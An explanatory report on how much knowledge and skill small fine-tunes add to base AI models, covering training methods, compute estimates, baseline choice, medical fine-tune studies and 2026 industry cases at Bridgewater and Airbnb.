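# How much domain capability small fine-tunes add to base models

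## What is a small fine-tune, and what would count as added capability?

Fine-tuning means training an existing AI model further. A developer might take a general language model, like those behind ChatGPT, and train it on material from one field, such as clinical notes, court judgments or records of software flaws. A fine-tune counts as small if it uses less than about 1% of the compute (total arithmetic) used to train the model it starts from. Many use far less.

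The size of the gain matters for policy. Some laws attach duties to models trained with more than a set amount of compute, but these laws won't work as intended if anyone can make a model below that threshold dangerous with very little further training. If small fine-tunes mostly bring out abilities the original model already had, a developer who tests that model thoroughly enough can find the danger before release.

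### From raw text to a released model

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, that turn a stretch of text into a prediction of what comes next. Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training. The developer runs trillions of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, through the model. After each batch, an algorithm slightly adjusts the parameters to make the tokens that actually came next more probable. The result is a raw pretrained model. It has learned a good deal of medicine and law from the text, but it only continues text, so it may well follow an exam question with another question instead of an answer.

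Post-training is everything after pretraining. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a model family whose data and intermediate versions are all public, so the stages are unusually easy to see. Pretraining started with up to 5.9 trillion tokens of web pages, academic papers and code, followed by 100 billion tokens of better text with a lot of mathematics, code and question answering, and then a batch of long documents. The three steps of post-training were imitation of good answers, training on pairs of better and worse answers (preference tuning), and reinforcement learning. For the 32-billion-parameter version, the pretraining stages took about 47 days and post-training took about nine, on a cluster of 1,024 chips.

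Some researchers use "base model" to mean the raw pretrained model, and others use it to mean the released model, which has already been through the developer's post-training. A fine-tune's measured gain depends on which one it is compared with, and the difference between the two gains can be larger than the effect under study.

### Ways of adapting a model

Continued pretraining, the simplest method, gives a model more of the same prediction training on text from one field. Gururangan, Marasović and colleagues (2020), in *Don't Stop Pretraining*, tested it on RoBERTa, a small early model that learned by filling in blanked-out words. They trained it on between 2 and 8 billion tokens from each of four fields, and then on labelled tasks. Extra computer science text raised the score from 63.0 to 75.4 on a task that sorted citations in scientific papers by their purpose. Extra news text left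 the score at 93.9 on a task that sorted news stories by topic, and RoBERTa's original training had already included news. As a control, they also tried news text for the citation task. The score rose only to 66.4, so most of the gain came from using text from the right field, not from the extra training alone. The citation test had only 139 items, so its scores are imprecise.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model on example inputs paired with the outputs the developer wants, such as case descriptions paired with diagnoses. It is a common way to specialise a model, but it has a reputation for damaging the model's other abilities. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SFT Doesn't Always Hurt General Capabilities*, found that making smaller adjustments at each training step avoids much of that damage with little loss of performance in the target field. None of the methods they tried removed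 the trade-off completely.

LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, concerns which numbers the training changes, and it works with any kind of training material. Most of a model's parameters sit in large matrices. Full fine-tuning adjusts every entry. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed freezing each original matrix W and training two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is added to it:

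W′ = W + BA

A matrix with 12,288 rows and columns, the width of GPT-3, holds about 151 million numbers. At rank 8, B has 8 columns and A has 8 rows, and together they hold about 197,000 numbers, or 0.13% as many. B starts at zero, so training begins from exactly the original model. On GPT-3, Hu and colleagues cut the file that stores an adaptation from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes.

The rank of a LoRA adapter limits how much it can learn. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) summarises earlier work on code and mathematics with Llama-2-7B, where LoRA adapters of rank 16 and 64 did worse than full fine-tuning, and rank 256 closed the gap for instruction examples but not for continued pretraining. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* reports no gap on datasets of the size usual in post-training, provided the adapter covers all the model's layers, and slower learning once the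 dataset exceeds the adapter's capacity. So when a LoRA fine-tune on a large body of text adds little knowledge, the adapter may be the cause, and the result is weak evidence about what full fine-tuning would do.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards trains a model without example answers. The model attempts a task, usually several times, and a program checks each result. Training then makes the attempts that scored above the average for that task's attempts more likely. In the chess experiments in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026), an attempt at a puzzle earns a reward of 1 if every move is right and 0 otherwise. Cursor, a company that makes programming tools, describes a software task in *Introducing Composer 2.5*, its account of a coding model. Cursor removes a feature from a working program, asks the model to rebuild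 it, and checks the result with the program's own tests.

Thinking Machines estimates that a pass or fail result carries roughly one bit of information per attempt, so 10,000 problems with 32 attempts each supply at most 320,000 bits. Even a rank-1 LoRA on an 8-billion-parameter model has 3 million parameters to store them in, and rank 1 matched full fine-tuning in their mathematics experiments. But the starting model has to succeed occasionally, because if every attempt fails, there is no above-average attempt to reinforce and the model learns nothing.

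Distillation trains one model (the student) on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model (the teacher). *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) cites Anthropic's disclosure that the Chinese company MiniMax had extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude models for this purpose. Distillation makes it harder to measure the resources behind a model's capability, because the small amount of compute used to train the student excludes whatever was used to make the teacher.

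### Counting the compute

The standard unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation, and the standard estimate for training is

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens.

*SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (2026) breaks down the 6. Running a token through the model costs about 2 FLOP per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Working backwards to find how each parameter should change costs about 4 more. (Some models use only part of themselves for each token, and for those the active parameters are the ones to count.)

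Take a model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of pretraining:

6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Fine-tuning all of it on 100 million tokens, perhaps 75 million English words, takes

6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (100 × 10⁶) = 4.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP

The fine-tune uses 0.0007% of the pretraining compute, or one part in 150,000. The parameter count cancels, so for a single pass over the data the ratio is fine-tuning tokens divided by pretraining tokens. For this model, the 1% threshold is 150 billion fine-tuning tokens, so "small" covers a very wide range. At the chip speeds, efficiencies and rental prices that Denain and Wu assume for Chinese developers, the fine-tune would cost between $50 and $240, and the pretraining between $8 million and $35 million.

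LoRA reduces compute less than its parameter counts suggest, because every token still has to pass through the whole frozen model. Thinking Machines calculates that LoRA uses slightly more than two thirds of the compute of full fine-tuning. LoRA mainly saves memory, which determines what hardware a person needs.

The formula underestimates the compute used in reinforcement learning. The model has to generate attempts before it can learn from them, which takes another 2 FLOP per parameter per token and raises the total from 6 to 8. Real runs can use much more. *Divergent Paths* (2026) reports a run with an 8-billion-parameter model in which generating attempts took 89% of the compute and training on them took 11%. At 2 FLOP per parameter per token for generation and 6 for training, that is about 24 tokens processed during generation for each token trained on. Part of the reason is that the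 algorithm discards all the attempts at a problem when they get the same reward. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (Wilhelm, 2026) also counts the compute used to score attempts, which can matter when another model does the scoring.

Chips also run less efficiently during reinforcement learning. Denain and Wu assume 5 to 20% of peak speed, against 15 to 35% for pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, and they give an even lower figure for reinforcement learning in their appendix. After the first Olmo 3 release, Ettinger and colleagues continued their best reinforcement learning run for 21 days on 224 chips. That extension alone used about 12% as much chip time as the main pretraining run. Its share of the FLOP is probably lower, but it would be a mistake to assume that a reinforcement learning fine-tune is small without calculating its compute.

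Some specialised models are not small fine-tunes. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes continued pretraining on code followed by large-scale reinforcement learning, starting from Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download). For the successor, Composer 2.5, The Decoder reported in *Cursor's Composer 2.5 matches Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 benchmarks* that 85% of the compute went into this kind of additional training. If the other 15% is Kimi's original training, Cursor used more than five times as much compute to adapt the model as Moonshot, Kimi's developer, used to train it. Composer's scores are good evidence that specialisation works, but they help little in estimating how much capability a fine-tune costing a few hundred dollars can add.

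These figures cover only the successful runs. Ettinger and colleagues ran four versions of their supervised stage in parallel to choose a learning rate, and a newcomer to a field can expect some failed runs too.

### Why a score goes up

Fine-tuning can raise a model's test score by teaching it the subject or by stopping it from refusing questions. For example, a released model might decline 30 of the 100 questions on a virology exam as too dangerous and get 60 of the other 70 right, for a score of 60. If it is then trained to answer everything, and does equally well on the questions it used to decline, it scores about 86 with no more virology knowledge than before. These numbers are invented, but the arithmetic applies to any test on which the model refuses some questions. Raw pretrained models have mostly had no training in refusal, so this source of gain matters mainly when the starting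 point is a released model.

Format is another possibility. A marking program may look for a single letter, while the model writes a paragraph without giving one. A few hundred examples can fix that, and so can a better prompt. Ettinger and colleagues point to earlier work in which repairing the prompt template, the fixed wording and markers around each question, helped more than the reinforcement learning did.

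Better tool use can also raise a score. Cursor gives the example of a coding agent that calls a tool it does not have. The agent gets an error message and continues, and one mistake among hundreds of calls barely affects the final reward. Cursor inserts a reminder of the available tools at the point of the mistake, records how the reminder shifts the model's probabilities, and trains the model to match the shifted probabilities without the reminder. This is distillation with the model as its own teacher. The agent then wastes fewer steps, but it has learned nothing new about programming.

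The remaining kinds of gain are knowledge and skill. In *CantoneseLLM v2*, Cheng, Cheng and colleagues (2026) adapted two sizes of the open-weight model Qwen3 to Cantonese and Hong Kong matters, testing after each stage. Continued pretraining on 784 million tokens supplied local facts and vocabulary and raised the smaller model's average on a Hong Kong benchmark by 3.25%. It did not teach the model to follow instructions. Later preference tuning restored the habit of writing out reasoning before an answer, but they report that it could not supply the ability to solve the problem. It is harder to tell whether training has added a skill than a fact. If a chess model starts finding a winning move it used to miss, the training may have created the ability or only made a rare success common, and researchers dispute which of the two reinforcement learning usually does.

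Strictly, only knowledge and skill count as added capability. The rest is elicitation, or getting a model to show an ability it already has. An evaluator can remove much of the effect of elicitation from a comparison by counting refusals, showing the original model a few worked examples of the format, and giving it the same tools as the fine-tuned one. The distinction has limits when the concern is misuse, because a model that has only stopped refusing is still more useful to a poisoner. But it does affect where to look for the danger, because the original developer could have found an ability the model already had.

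### Compared with what?

The Cantonese project also shows how much the answer depends on the baseline. Compared with the raw pretrained models, continued pretraining produced gains of 3.25% for the 8-billion-parameter model and 1.16% for the 30-billion-parameter model. Cheng and colleagues then gave both models the ability to follow instructions without further training, by subtracting Qwen3's raw weights from its released weights and adding the difference to their own. This made the released model the fair comparison. The adapted 8-billion-parameter model beat it by 3.18%, but the adapted 30-billion-parameter model fell 2.55% short. That loss was concentrated in an English test where about 4% of the model's responses had trouble ending, so at least part of it looks like a formatting problem rather than lost knowledge.

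The third yardstick is a newer or larger general model that a user could choose instead. The raw 30-billion-parameter model, with no Cantonese training, beat the adapted 8-billion-parameter model in four of the benchmark's five categories. The adapted model stayed ahead only on Hong Kong culture. A hospital or ministry that must run a model on its own modest hardware may still want the adapted one, and Cheng and colleagues give local deployment as a main reason for such projects now that general models cover most languages. A user who could run the larger model would have gained very little from the fine-tune.

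The raw model is the right baseline for studying what a stage of training does, but it overstates what the fine-tune adds, because part of the gain comes from ordinary post-training that the released model already has. A better test of what a fine-tune adds in practice is to compare the fine-tuned model with the exact model it came from, taking equal care over prompts and tools for both. Comparison with the next general model matters most for deciding whether to fine-tune at all, and the answer can change with every new release.

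Even a matched comparison can mislead if the test conditions suit one model better. *Budget Internalization* (2026) reports on a small Qwen model trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, with every answer cut off at about 8,000 tokens. On problems from a competition for strong school students, the trained model scored 41.3 points above the original model under the same limit, but 22.3 points below it when the limit was 64,000 tokens. The original kept improving as it reasoned for longer, while the trained model had learned to finish early and gained little from the extra room. An evaluator who tested only at the short limit would have reported a large gain in mathematics, even though letting the original model write more would have produced better results than the training did.

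## How much has medical fine-tuning improved on the base models?

Medicine has more matched comparisons than any other field because developers have built and released many medical models based on open-weight general models. The medical models of 2023 and 2024 mostly did no better than their base models when both had good prompts. Newer medical models score higher than their base models in 2026 tests, but a user could often have gained more by choosing a better general model of about the same size.

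### Giving each model its own best prompt

By 2024, developers usually released a medical version of a strong open-weight model soon after the original came out. The standard method was to continue pretraining the model on biomedical papers, mostly from PubMed, and developers typically reported higher scores on medical exam questions. *Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Jeong, Garg and colleagues, 2024) compared seven of these medical language models, ranging from 7 to 70 billion parameters, with the exact models they came from. Four had started from raw pretrained models and three from released ones. The tests were 13 sets of multiple-choice questions from licensing and entrance exams, research abstracts, and subjects such as anatomy and virology.

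A prompt's layout can change a model's score, and the best layout often differs between models. So Jeong and colleagues searched for the best prompt for each model on each test. They tried 11 layouts, each with 10 sets of three worked examples, on up to 500 practice questions, and used the best of the 110 combinations in the real test. If a medical model's developers had recommended a full layout, the researchers kept it and searched only over the examples.

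They also accounted for chance. Some of the tests are small, and a gap of a few points means little on a test like medical genetics, which has 100 questions. For each test, they drew questions at random, with repeats, to make a new test of the same size, and calculated the difference in accuracy between the two models. They did this 10,000 times. They counted a win for the medical model only if the middle 95% of those differences lay entirely above zero, a loss only if it lay entirely below, and a tie otherwise.

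With three worked examples in the prompt (3-shot), the medical language models won 12.1% of comparisons against their base models, tied 49.8% and lost 38.2%. Without examples (zero-shot), they won 9.4%. If two models were equally able, the medical one would still win about 2.5% of the time, so some of these wins are probably luck.

Much of the apparent damage from medical training was in how the models answered rather than in what they knew about medicine. The original marking required a clear match with one of the options, so a model that repeated the whole list or gave an ambiguous answer got no credit. When Jeong and colleagues restricted every model to answering with a letter, the 3-shot loss rate fell from 38.2% to 14.7%, and ties rose to 74.1%. BioMedGPT-LM-7B, the worst performer, went from losing 92.3% of its comparisons to losing 23.1%. The overall win rate barely moved, at 11.2%,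 so medical training rarely produced a measurable gain under either kind of marking.

### How an unequal test creates a gain

Jeong and colleagues then removed their safeguards to see how much each mattered. First they chose the best prompt for the medical model and gave the same prompt to the general one. In the 3-shot setting, while still accounting for chance, this raised the medical models' average win rate from 12% to 24% and cut their loss rate from 38% to 12%.

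With the shared prompt, Clinical-Camel-70B, a medical version of Llama-2-70B, went from winning none of its comparisons and losing 36.4% to winning 54.5% and losing none. In an extended version of the study, *The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models*, Jeong, Mani and colleagues (2025) print the two layouts that the search had picked for one of the tests. Clinical-Camel's layout put asterisks around the words "Question" and "Answer" and an equals sign after them, while Llama-2's put hash signs before them and a colon after. The instruction was identical, and the only other important difference was the choice of worked examples.

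A shared prompt doesn't always favour the medical model. BioMistral-7B was the only one of the seven that won more than it lost both with and without examples. Its 3-shot win rate fell from 46.2% to zero when the general model used BioMistral's prompt. BioMistral had the same prompt in both tests, so the general model must have done better with the borrowed prompt than with the one the search had found for it. This suggests that even a search of 110 combinations can miss a good prompt, and that the study's one consistent success was partly due to how the general model was prompted.

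Ignoring luck also inflates the win rate. Two equally good models almost never get the same score, so if the higher score always counts as a win, each wins about half the time. The 3-shot win rate of LLaVA-Med, a medical model that also reads images, rose from 12.5% to 62.5% when Jeong and colleagues compared raw scores without accounting for chance. Five of its eight tests had only 25 questions each.

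Removing both safeguards raised the medical language models' zero-shot win rate from 9.4% to 70.5%, even though the models themselves hadn't changed. This is a good reason to be careful with developers' own claims from this period. Jeong and colleagues reviewed how the developers of nine medical model families had tested their work. Six had compared the medical model with its base model, but none had tested whether the differences were statistically significant.

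### Clinical notes, and training for the test

Exam questions are a narrow test of usefulness in a hospital, so the extended study added eight tests based on real clinical notes and raised the number of medical language models to ten. Clinical notes are full of abbreviations and broken grammar and don't look much like PubMed articles. In the 3-shot setting, the medical models won 26.7% of comparisons on notes, tied 16.7% and lost 56.7%. These figures cover only three of the eight tests, because the notes in the others were too long to fit into a prompt with worked examples.

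The note tests also show how much a comparison with a raw base model can exaggerate the benefit of fine-tuning. Without examples, Clinical-Camel beat its base model, the raw version of Llama-2-70B, on seven of the eight tests and lost none. But the raw model had never learned to follow instructions, while Clinical-Camel's training data included conversations. When both models saw three worked examples, Clinical-Camel won none of the three remaining tests and lost two. Most of its advantage on those tests seems to have come from being able to answer a question when asked. This doesn't explain every gain, because Med42-v1-70B, another medical version of the same raw model, still won two of the three.

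Developers also often argue that medical pretraining may give a better starting point for further training, even if it doesn't help immediately. Jeong and colleagues tested this by using LoRA to train the medical and base models in each pair on the practice questions for each test. After this training, the medical models won 53.8% of comparisons on medical knowledge and lost none, with an average gain of 1.6 percentage points. On clinical notes, 90.7% of comparisons were ties.

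So training on medical text helped a little. The medical models built on Llama 3 won less often here than most of those built on the older Llama 2. One plausible reason is that newer general models had already learned more from the same papers. Jeong and colleagues point out that open pretraining collections often include PubMed, so continued pretraining on it can partly repeat what the model has already seen. Similarly, extra news text did nothing for RoBERTa, which had already trained on news.

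### Newer medical models score higher

*Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) tested six newer medical models along with dozens of general ones. Its main suite covers more than 60,000 questions with checkable answers, including exam questions, medical calculations and long patient records. A second suite has open-ended tasks, which other AI models mark.

They rank models by mean win rate. On each test, they compare a model with every other model in the study:

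win rate = (models beaten + ½ × models tied) / number of other models

They then average over the tests, weighting each by the logarithm of its number of questions, so a test with 10,000 questions counts twice as much as one with 100. A score of 0.5 is average for the field. This score differs from the win rates above, which counted only a model's clear wins over its own base model.

The published scores are also closer together than the formula should make them. A model that came last on every test should score 0, but Gemma 3 4B, near the bottom of the table, has 0.321, and the leader, Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview, has only 0.663. Because the range is so narrow, a difference of 0.05 is larger than it looks. The scores may be bunched because the calculation compared models question by question, where most comparisons end in ties.

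| General model | Medical model | General score | Medical score | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | MedGemma 4B | 0.321 | 0.378 | +0.057 |
| Gemma 3 27B | MedGemma 27B | 0.461 | 0.502 | +0.041 |
| Ling Flash 2.0 | AntAngelMed | 0.517 | 0.552 | +0.035 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Baichuan-M2 | 0.500 | 0.552 | +0.052 |
| Qwen3 235B Thinking | Baichuan-M3 | 0.603 | 0.598 | −0.005 |

The general models in these pairs are released models, so the gains don't come just from ordinary instruction-following. MedGemma is Google's medical version of its open-weight Gemma, and Warner and colleagues report that its gains, like AntAngelMed's, hold on most of the individual tests. MedGemma 4B 1.5, a newer 4-billion-parameter version, scored 0.376, about the same as the first.

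For both MedGemma models, medical training raised scores by most of the difference between one size class and the next. MedGemma 4B's gain is about 70% of the gap between the average model with fewer than 7 billion parameters (0.373) and the average model with 7 to 19 billion (0.455). MedGemma 27B's gain is almost as big as the gap between the average model with 20 to 40 billion parameters (0.502) and the average larger model that still fits on a single server (0.546).

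But both Gemma models started well below the average for their size, and the medical training only raised them to that average. Qwen3 4B Thinking, a general model the same size as MedGemma 4B, scored 0.489. Switching from Gemma to Qwen would have improved a user's score about three times as much as switching from Gemma to MedGemma. MedGemma 27B scored about the same as the general Qwen3 8B, which has less than a third as many parameters.

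Results for the Baichuan models, from a Chinese developer, are harder to interpret because Baichuan-M2 reasons at length before answering, and the version of Qwen2.5 that Warner and colleagues compared it with doesn't. Such reasoning can raise scores without any medical training. In the same tests, the reasoning version of Qwen3 30B-A3B beat its ordinary version by 0.027, about half of Baichuan-M2's apparent gain. That reasoning version, a general model, also scored slightly higher than Baichuan-M2 (0.559 against 0.552), though Baichuan-M2 did better on the open-ended tasks (0.476 against 0.413).

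Baichuan-M3 is the fairer comparison, because its base model already reasoned at length. It gained nothing on the checkable questions but scored 0.568 on the open-ended ones, against 0.516 for the base model, so its training may have improved something that multiple-choice exams don't measure. Warner and colleagues also found that Baichuan-M3 appeared to have lost the ability to call tools, such as a calculator, in training.

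The Gemma pairs have a similar problem with reasoning. MedGemma 27B needed about 40 hours of chip time to get through the main suite, and Gemma 3 27B needed about 6. Chip time is only a rough guide because Warner and colleagues had not optimized their serving software for every model, but a gap this large suggests that MedGemma wrote much longer answers, which may account for some of its gain. The sampling settings also differed. MedGemma always produced its most probable next token, while Gemma picked tokens with some randomness. Each setting followed the developer's recommendation or a common default, but a strictly matched comparison would have tried both settings on both models.

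### When the model can read the sources

If medical fine-tuning mainly supplies facts, it should help less when a model can look up the relevant research. *MedMeta* (Ha, Favre and Portet, 2026) tested this with 81 published meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies on one question. Models were asked to write each paper's conclusion, and three AI judges scored their answers from 0 to 5.

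When the models had only the title, MedGemma 27B averaged 2.17 and Gemma 27B averaged 1.77, a statistically significant difference of 0.40 (p = 0.004). When both models also had summaries of all the studies in the meta-analysis, MedGemma scored 2.72 and Gemma 2.58, a difference of 0.14 that narrowly missed significance (p = 0.054). Adding the summaries raised Gemma's score by 0.81, about twice the gain from medical fine-tuning when the models had only the title.

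Ha and colleagues conclude that improving search may be a better use of effort than fine-tuning. The comparison with Gemma's own improvement supports this, but it is less clear that MedGemma's advantage disappears, because they tested for a difference between the models in each condition, not for whether the difference had shrunk. They also ran a more realistic version, in which a search system had to find the relevant summaries among 25,000. MedGemma led by 0.31 with five documents per search and by 0.15 with ten, so its advantage may depend on how good the search is.

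Human judges with backgrounds in pharmacy, biology and health scored a sample of 20 meta-analyses. They gave MedGemma leads of 0.43 without sources and 0.15 with them, almost the same as the AI judges did. Neither lead was statistically significant, but with only 20 items, that is weak evidence against a real difference.

The general-purpose Qwen3 8B did as well here as it had in Medmarks. It matched MedGemma 27B's score of 2.72 with sources and scored slightly higher without them, 2.27 to 2.17. Medical training also didn't help models spot bad evidence. When Ha and colleagues reversed the factual claims in the summaries, both MedGemma and Gemma wrote confident false conclusions and scored about 1.

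### A test where the medical model did worse

*Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (Keng and Sun, 2026) compared the general-purpose Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with UltraMedical, a medical fine-tune from the same Llama 3.1 family. In one test, the models read an extract from a patient's record and chose the right definition of a medical term from five options. The general model got 76.1% right and the medical one 74.1%, but the margins of error overlap, so the gap may be due to chance. In the other test, the models decided whether a term was jargon that a layperson probably wouldn't understand. The general model scored 58.8% and the medical one 53.1%. Random guessing would score 50%.

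The second gap is too large to be due to chance, and nearly all of it came from one kind of mistake. UltraMedical alone mislabelled 368 terms, and 367 of those were ordinary words, such as "tablet" or "addiction", that it called jargon. Keng and Sun traced this tendency to a few internal components whose output pushed the model towards that label. After they adjusted how much each component contributed, UltraMedical recovered 3.0 of the 5.7 points. The medical training seems to have shifted the model's threshold for calling something jargon without removing its knowledge of the words.

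These were arguably not mistakes. Experts had marked all the terms as hard for people with no more than a seventh-grade education. Keng and Sun then used software to reclassify some as ordinary because their medical meaning was close to an everyday dictionary definition. UltraMedical's labeling of those words as jargon therefore matched the experts' judgment. The result is decent evidence that medical training doesn't automatically improve a model's handling of medical language, but weak evidence that it does harm.

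### Why the results differ

Differences in sensitivity could explain part of the disagreement. On a test with 150 questions, a real gain of one or two points would usually count as a tie under the rules that Jeong and colleagues used, whereas Warner and colleagues would detect it across tens of thousands of questions. But sensitivity can't explain all of the disagreement, because small, steady gains should have made the older models win clearly more often than they lost. They didn't, even when every model could answer only with a letter.

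Some of the older losses were due to marking. Warner and colleagues noticed that medical fine-tunes were especially prone to ignoring instructions about format, so their marking program accepts the letter, the text of the answer or both. The stricter marking of 2024 would have counted some of those answers as wrong. The size of this effect can be seen in the experiment with letter-only answers, which turned many losses into ties in the 3-shot setting but did not raise the win rate. Without worked examples, it raised the win rate from 9.4% to 16.9%, still only just above the loss rate of 14.5%.

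Prompt choice may still explain some of the newer gains. Warner and colleagues used one prompt per test, usually the one the test's creators had published, and did not search for each model's best prompt. This is fairer than tuning the prompt to the medical model, but a better prompt might still have helped Gemma more than MedGemma. Running the Gemma pairs through the 110-combination search would settle this, ideally with the same sampling settings and answer-length limit.

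Familiarity with the exams could also raise medical models' scores. Jeong and colleagues left out Clinical-Camel's results on a licensing exam because its developers had trained it on some of the exam's practice questions. The Medmarks scores include every test for every model. Several of those tests have large public sets of practice questions, and a medical model trained on them would have an advantage that might not carry over to patient care.

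The training has also changed. Most of the 2024 models came from continued pretraining on research papers, while Warner and colleagues credit the newer results to medical post-training. This is plausibly the main reason for the improvement, since post-training can teach a model to use information from its earlier training. But these studies all compare finished models that differ in recipe, amount of training and starting point at once, so they can't isolate the cause. A German clinical study has varied training length and model size directly. Keng and Sun tried to train their own controlled version of a medical model but gave up because the results weren't reliable enough to use.

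The extended study by Jeong and colleagues includes two sizes of Med42-v2, both built by training Llama 3 on much the same medical data. On clinical notes without worked examples, the 8-billion-parameter version won 37.5% of its comparisons and lost 12.5%, while the 70-billion-parameter version won 12.5% and lost 25%. These results fit the idea that medical training adds less when the starting model is already strong, but they are only a hint because they come from eight note tests. The shrinking gains from MedGemma 4B to MedGemma 27B also fit this idea.

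Warner and colleagues excluded most older medical models as badly out of date, so their results describe a handful of the best recent ones rather than typical medical fine-tunes. UltraMedical dates from 2024, so its poor results in a 2026 paper don't contradict the gains of newer models.

Medmarks appeared in May 2026, so it doesn't compare these medical models with the general models released that autumn. Baichuan-M2's results suggest that a lead of this size may not last long. It was clearly ahead of the Qwen2.5 model it was built on, but slightly behind a Qwen3 model of similar size from the next generation.

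## When does a fine-tuned model beat much larger general models?

Medical fine-tuning added little, and switching to a better general model often raised scores more. In other fields, some companies report that a fine-tuned open-weight model matched or beat the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google at a fraction of the cost. Four notable cases from 2026 are a document sorter at an investment firm, a content filter at Airbnb, a German tax-law model and a coding model. Fine-tuning helped in at least three of them and very probably in all four, but only the document sorter clearly beat the best general model it was compared with. Adapting the coding model also took more compute than building its base model.

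### Judgments that are hard to write down

Su, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Replicate Expert Judgment in Financial Tasks*, tried to automate the first step in an investment analyst's reading, which is deciding what deserves attention. They work at Bridgewater, a large investment firm, and did the study with Thinking Machines. They tested models on six tasks from analysts' daily work:

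- deciding whether a news article is relevant to a senior investor
- deciding whether a central bank document signals where interest rates are going
- deciding whether a research document helps answer an investor's question
- telling research documents that only repeat boilerplate from those with new analysis, and finding the last page of the new analysis
- finding where the boilerplate begins in a document
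- finding where the boilerplate begins in an email

Accuracy was the share of documents on which a model gave the same answer as Bridgewater's investors. The investors find these tasks trivial, but general models got about half right when the prompt only stated the task.

| General model | Plain prompt | Expert prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47.2% | 77.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50.1% | 74.3% |
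| GPT-5.4 | 47.2% | 75.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 48.5% | 78.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 45.6% | 78.0% |

For the expert prompts, Bridgewater's specialists wrote detailed instructions and changed some of the questions. News that a small company is going public, for example, is relevant to finance but hardly interests an investor who bets on whole economies. So the models now sorted articles as relevant and interesting, relevant but uninteresting, or irrelevant. Automatic methods for improving the prompts gave no further gain.

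Su and colleagues then fine-tuned the open-weight model Qwen3-235B, which Bridgewater reports scored 84.7%. The fine-tuned model made 29.8% fewer mistakes than GPT-5.5, the best general model in the test, and cost about a fourteenth as much to run. Its score also exceeded the 80% that investors said they would need to trust such a system.

Replacing the plain prompt with the expert prompt raised GPT-5.5's score by 29.7 points. This closed 82% of the gap with the fine-tuned model, which still led by 6.5 points. If Su and colleagues had tested only plain prompts, fine-tuning would have seemed to give a 36-point lead.

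The remaining 6.5 points took good labels and considerable skill. The first training labels came from non-experts, and many were wrong, so models trained on them did poorly. Having experts relabel everything would have been expensive, so the team trained a model on the flawed labels and ran it on the same documents. Where its prediction differed from the label, either the label was wrong or the document was hard to judge, and the team sent only those documents to the experts.

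Su and colleagues trained the model with reinforcement learning. A standard version produced what they call a "massive jump" in performance but stayed below 80%. Training on one task at a time in rotation, instead of mixing tasks within each batch, improved accuracy by 12.1%, and a different formula for learning from each attempt improved it by 10.1%. These figures seem to come from tests that removed one component at a time from the final recipe. If so, removing either one would have put the model below GPT-5.5, whether the percentages are relative or in points. A less experienced team with the same labels could easily have trained a model that did worse than a well-prompted general model.

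Thinking Machines has a commercial interest in the result because it sells Tinker, the fine-tuning service the team used. Bridgewater also benefits if people believe its investors' judgment is valuable and hard to copy. These interests are no reason to dismiss the numbers, but Bridgewater chose the tasks, supplied the labels and ran the test. The headline comparison also leaves out Qwen3-235B before fine-tuning, so the 6.5 points are the fine-tuned model's lead over a rival model, not its gain from fine-tuning.

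It is hard to tell how long the lead will last. Su and colleagues argue that general models are improving slowly at these tasks, and Claude gained only 0.8 points between February and late May. But GPT gained 2.4 points in seven weeks, and at that pace it would catch up in under five months.

### Matching large models with a very small one

Airbnb's classifier checks content for violations of the company's policy on pricing and payment transparency before users can publish it. It has to respond within 200 milliseconds and handles thousands of requests a minute. Gibson and Elmalaha, in *Frontier quality at 1% of the cost*, compared it with open-weight and proprietary models on 10,000 examples kept out of training.

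They scored the models by F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged items that really break the rules) with recall (the share of violations that the model catches):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The classifier started as Gemma4-E2B, an open-weight model with 2 billion effective parameters. Fine-tuning on hundreds of thousands of examples raised its F1 from 0.563 to 0.902. Both versions had the same prompt of about 400 words, so the comparison is close to matched. The baseline was apparently the released model rather than the raw one. The fine-tune was very probably small: 500,000 examples of 1,000 tokens each would total 500 million tokens, or 0.05% of a trillion-token pretraining run.

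The best proprietary models were about as accurate as the fine-tuned one. With the short prompt, GPT-6.1 Sol had a precision of 0.82, a recall of 0.96 and an F1 of 0.88. Gibson and Elmalaha also tried a 2,700-word prompt that described each kind of violation, with worked examples and common false alarms. This raised the proprietary models' scores by one to three points, roughly matching the fine-tuned model. The models that were fast enough for Airbnb improved only modestly with the longer prompt and remained far behind.

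The scoring slightly favoured the fine-tuned model. Because that model gives a probability for each item, Gibson and Elmalaha could try every cut-off and report the best F1. Most proprietary models gave only a yes or no, which left no cut-off to adjust. They found that plain accuracy ranked the models in almost the same order as F1, so the effect was probably small.

The main benefits were speed and price. The fine-tuned model typically answered in 35 milliseconds, compared with about 900 for GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, and at Airbnb's volume it cost around a hundredth as much. Below about 15 to 30 requests a minute, though, either general model would be cheaper than renting a chip for the fine-tuned one. Gibson and Elmalaha recommend a general model with a good prompt for low-volume work and for tasks that change from week to week.

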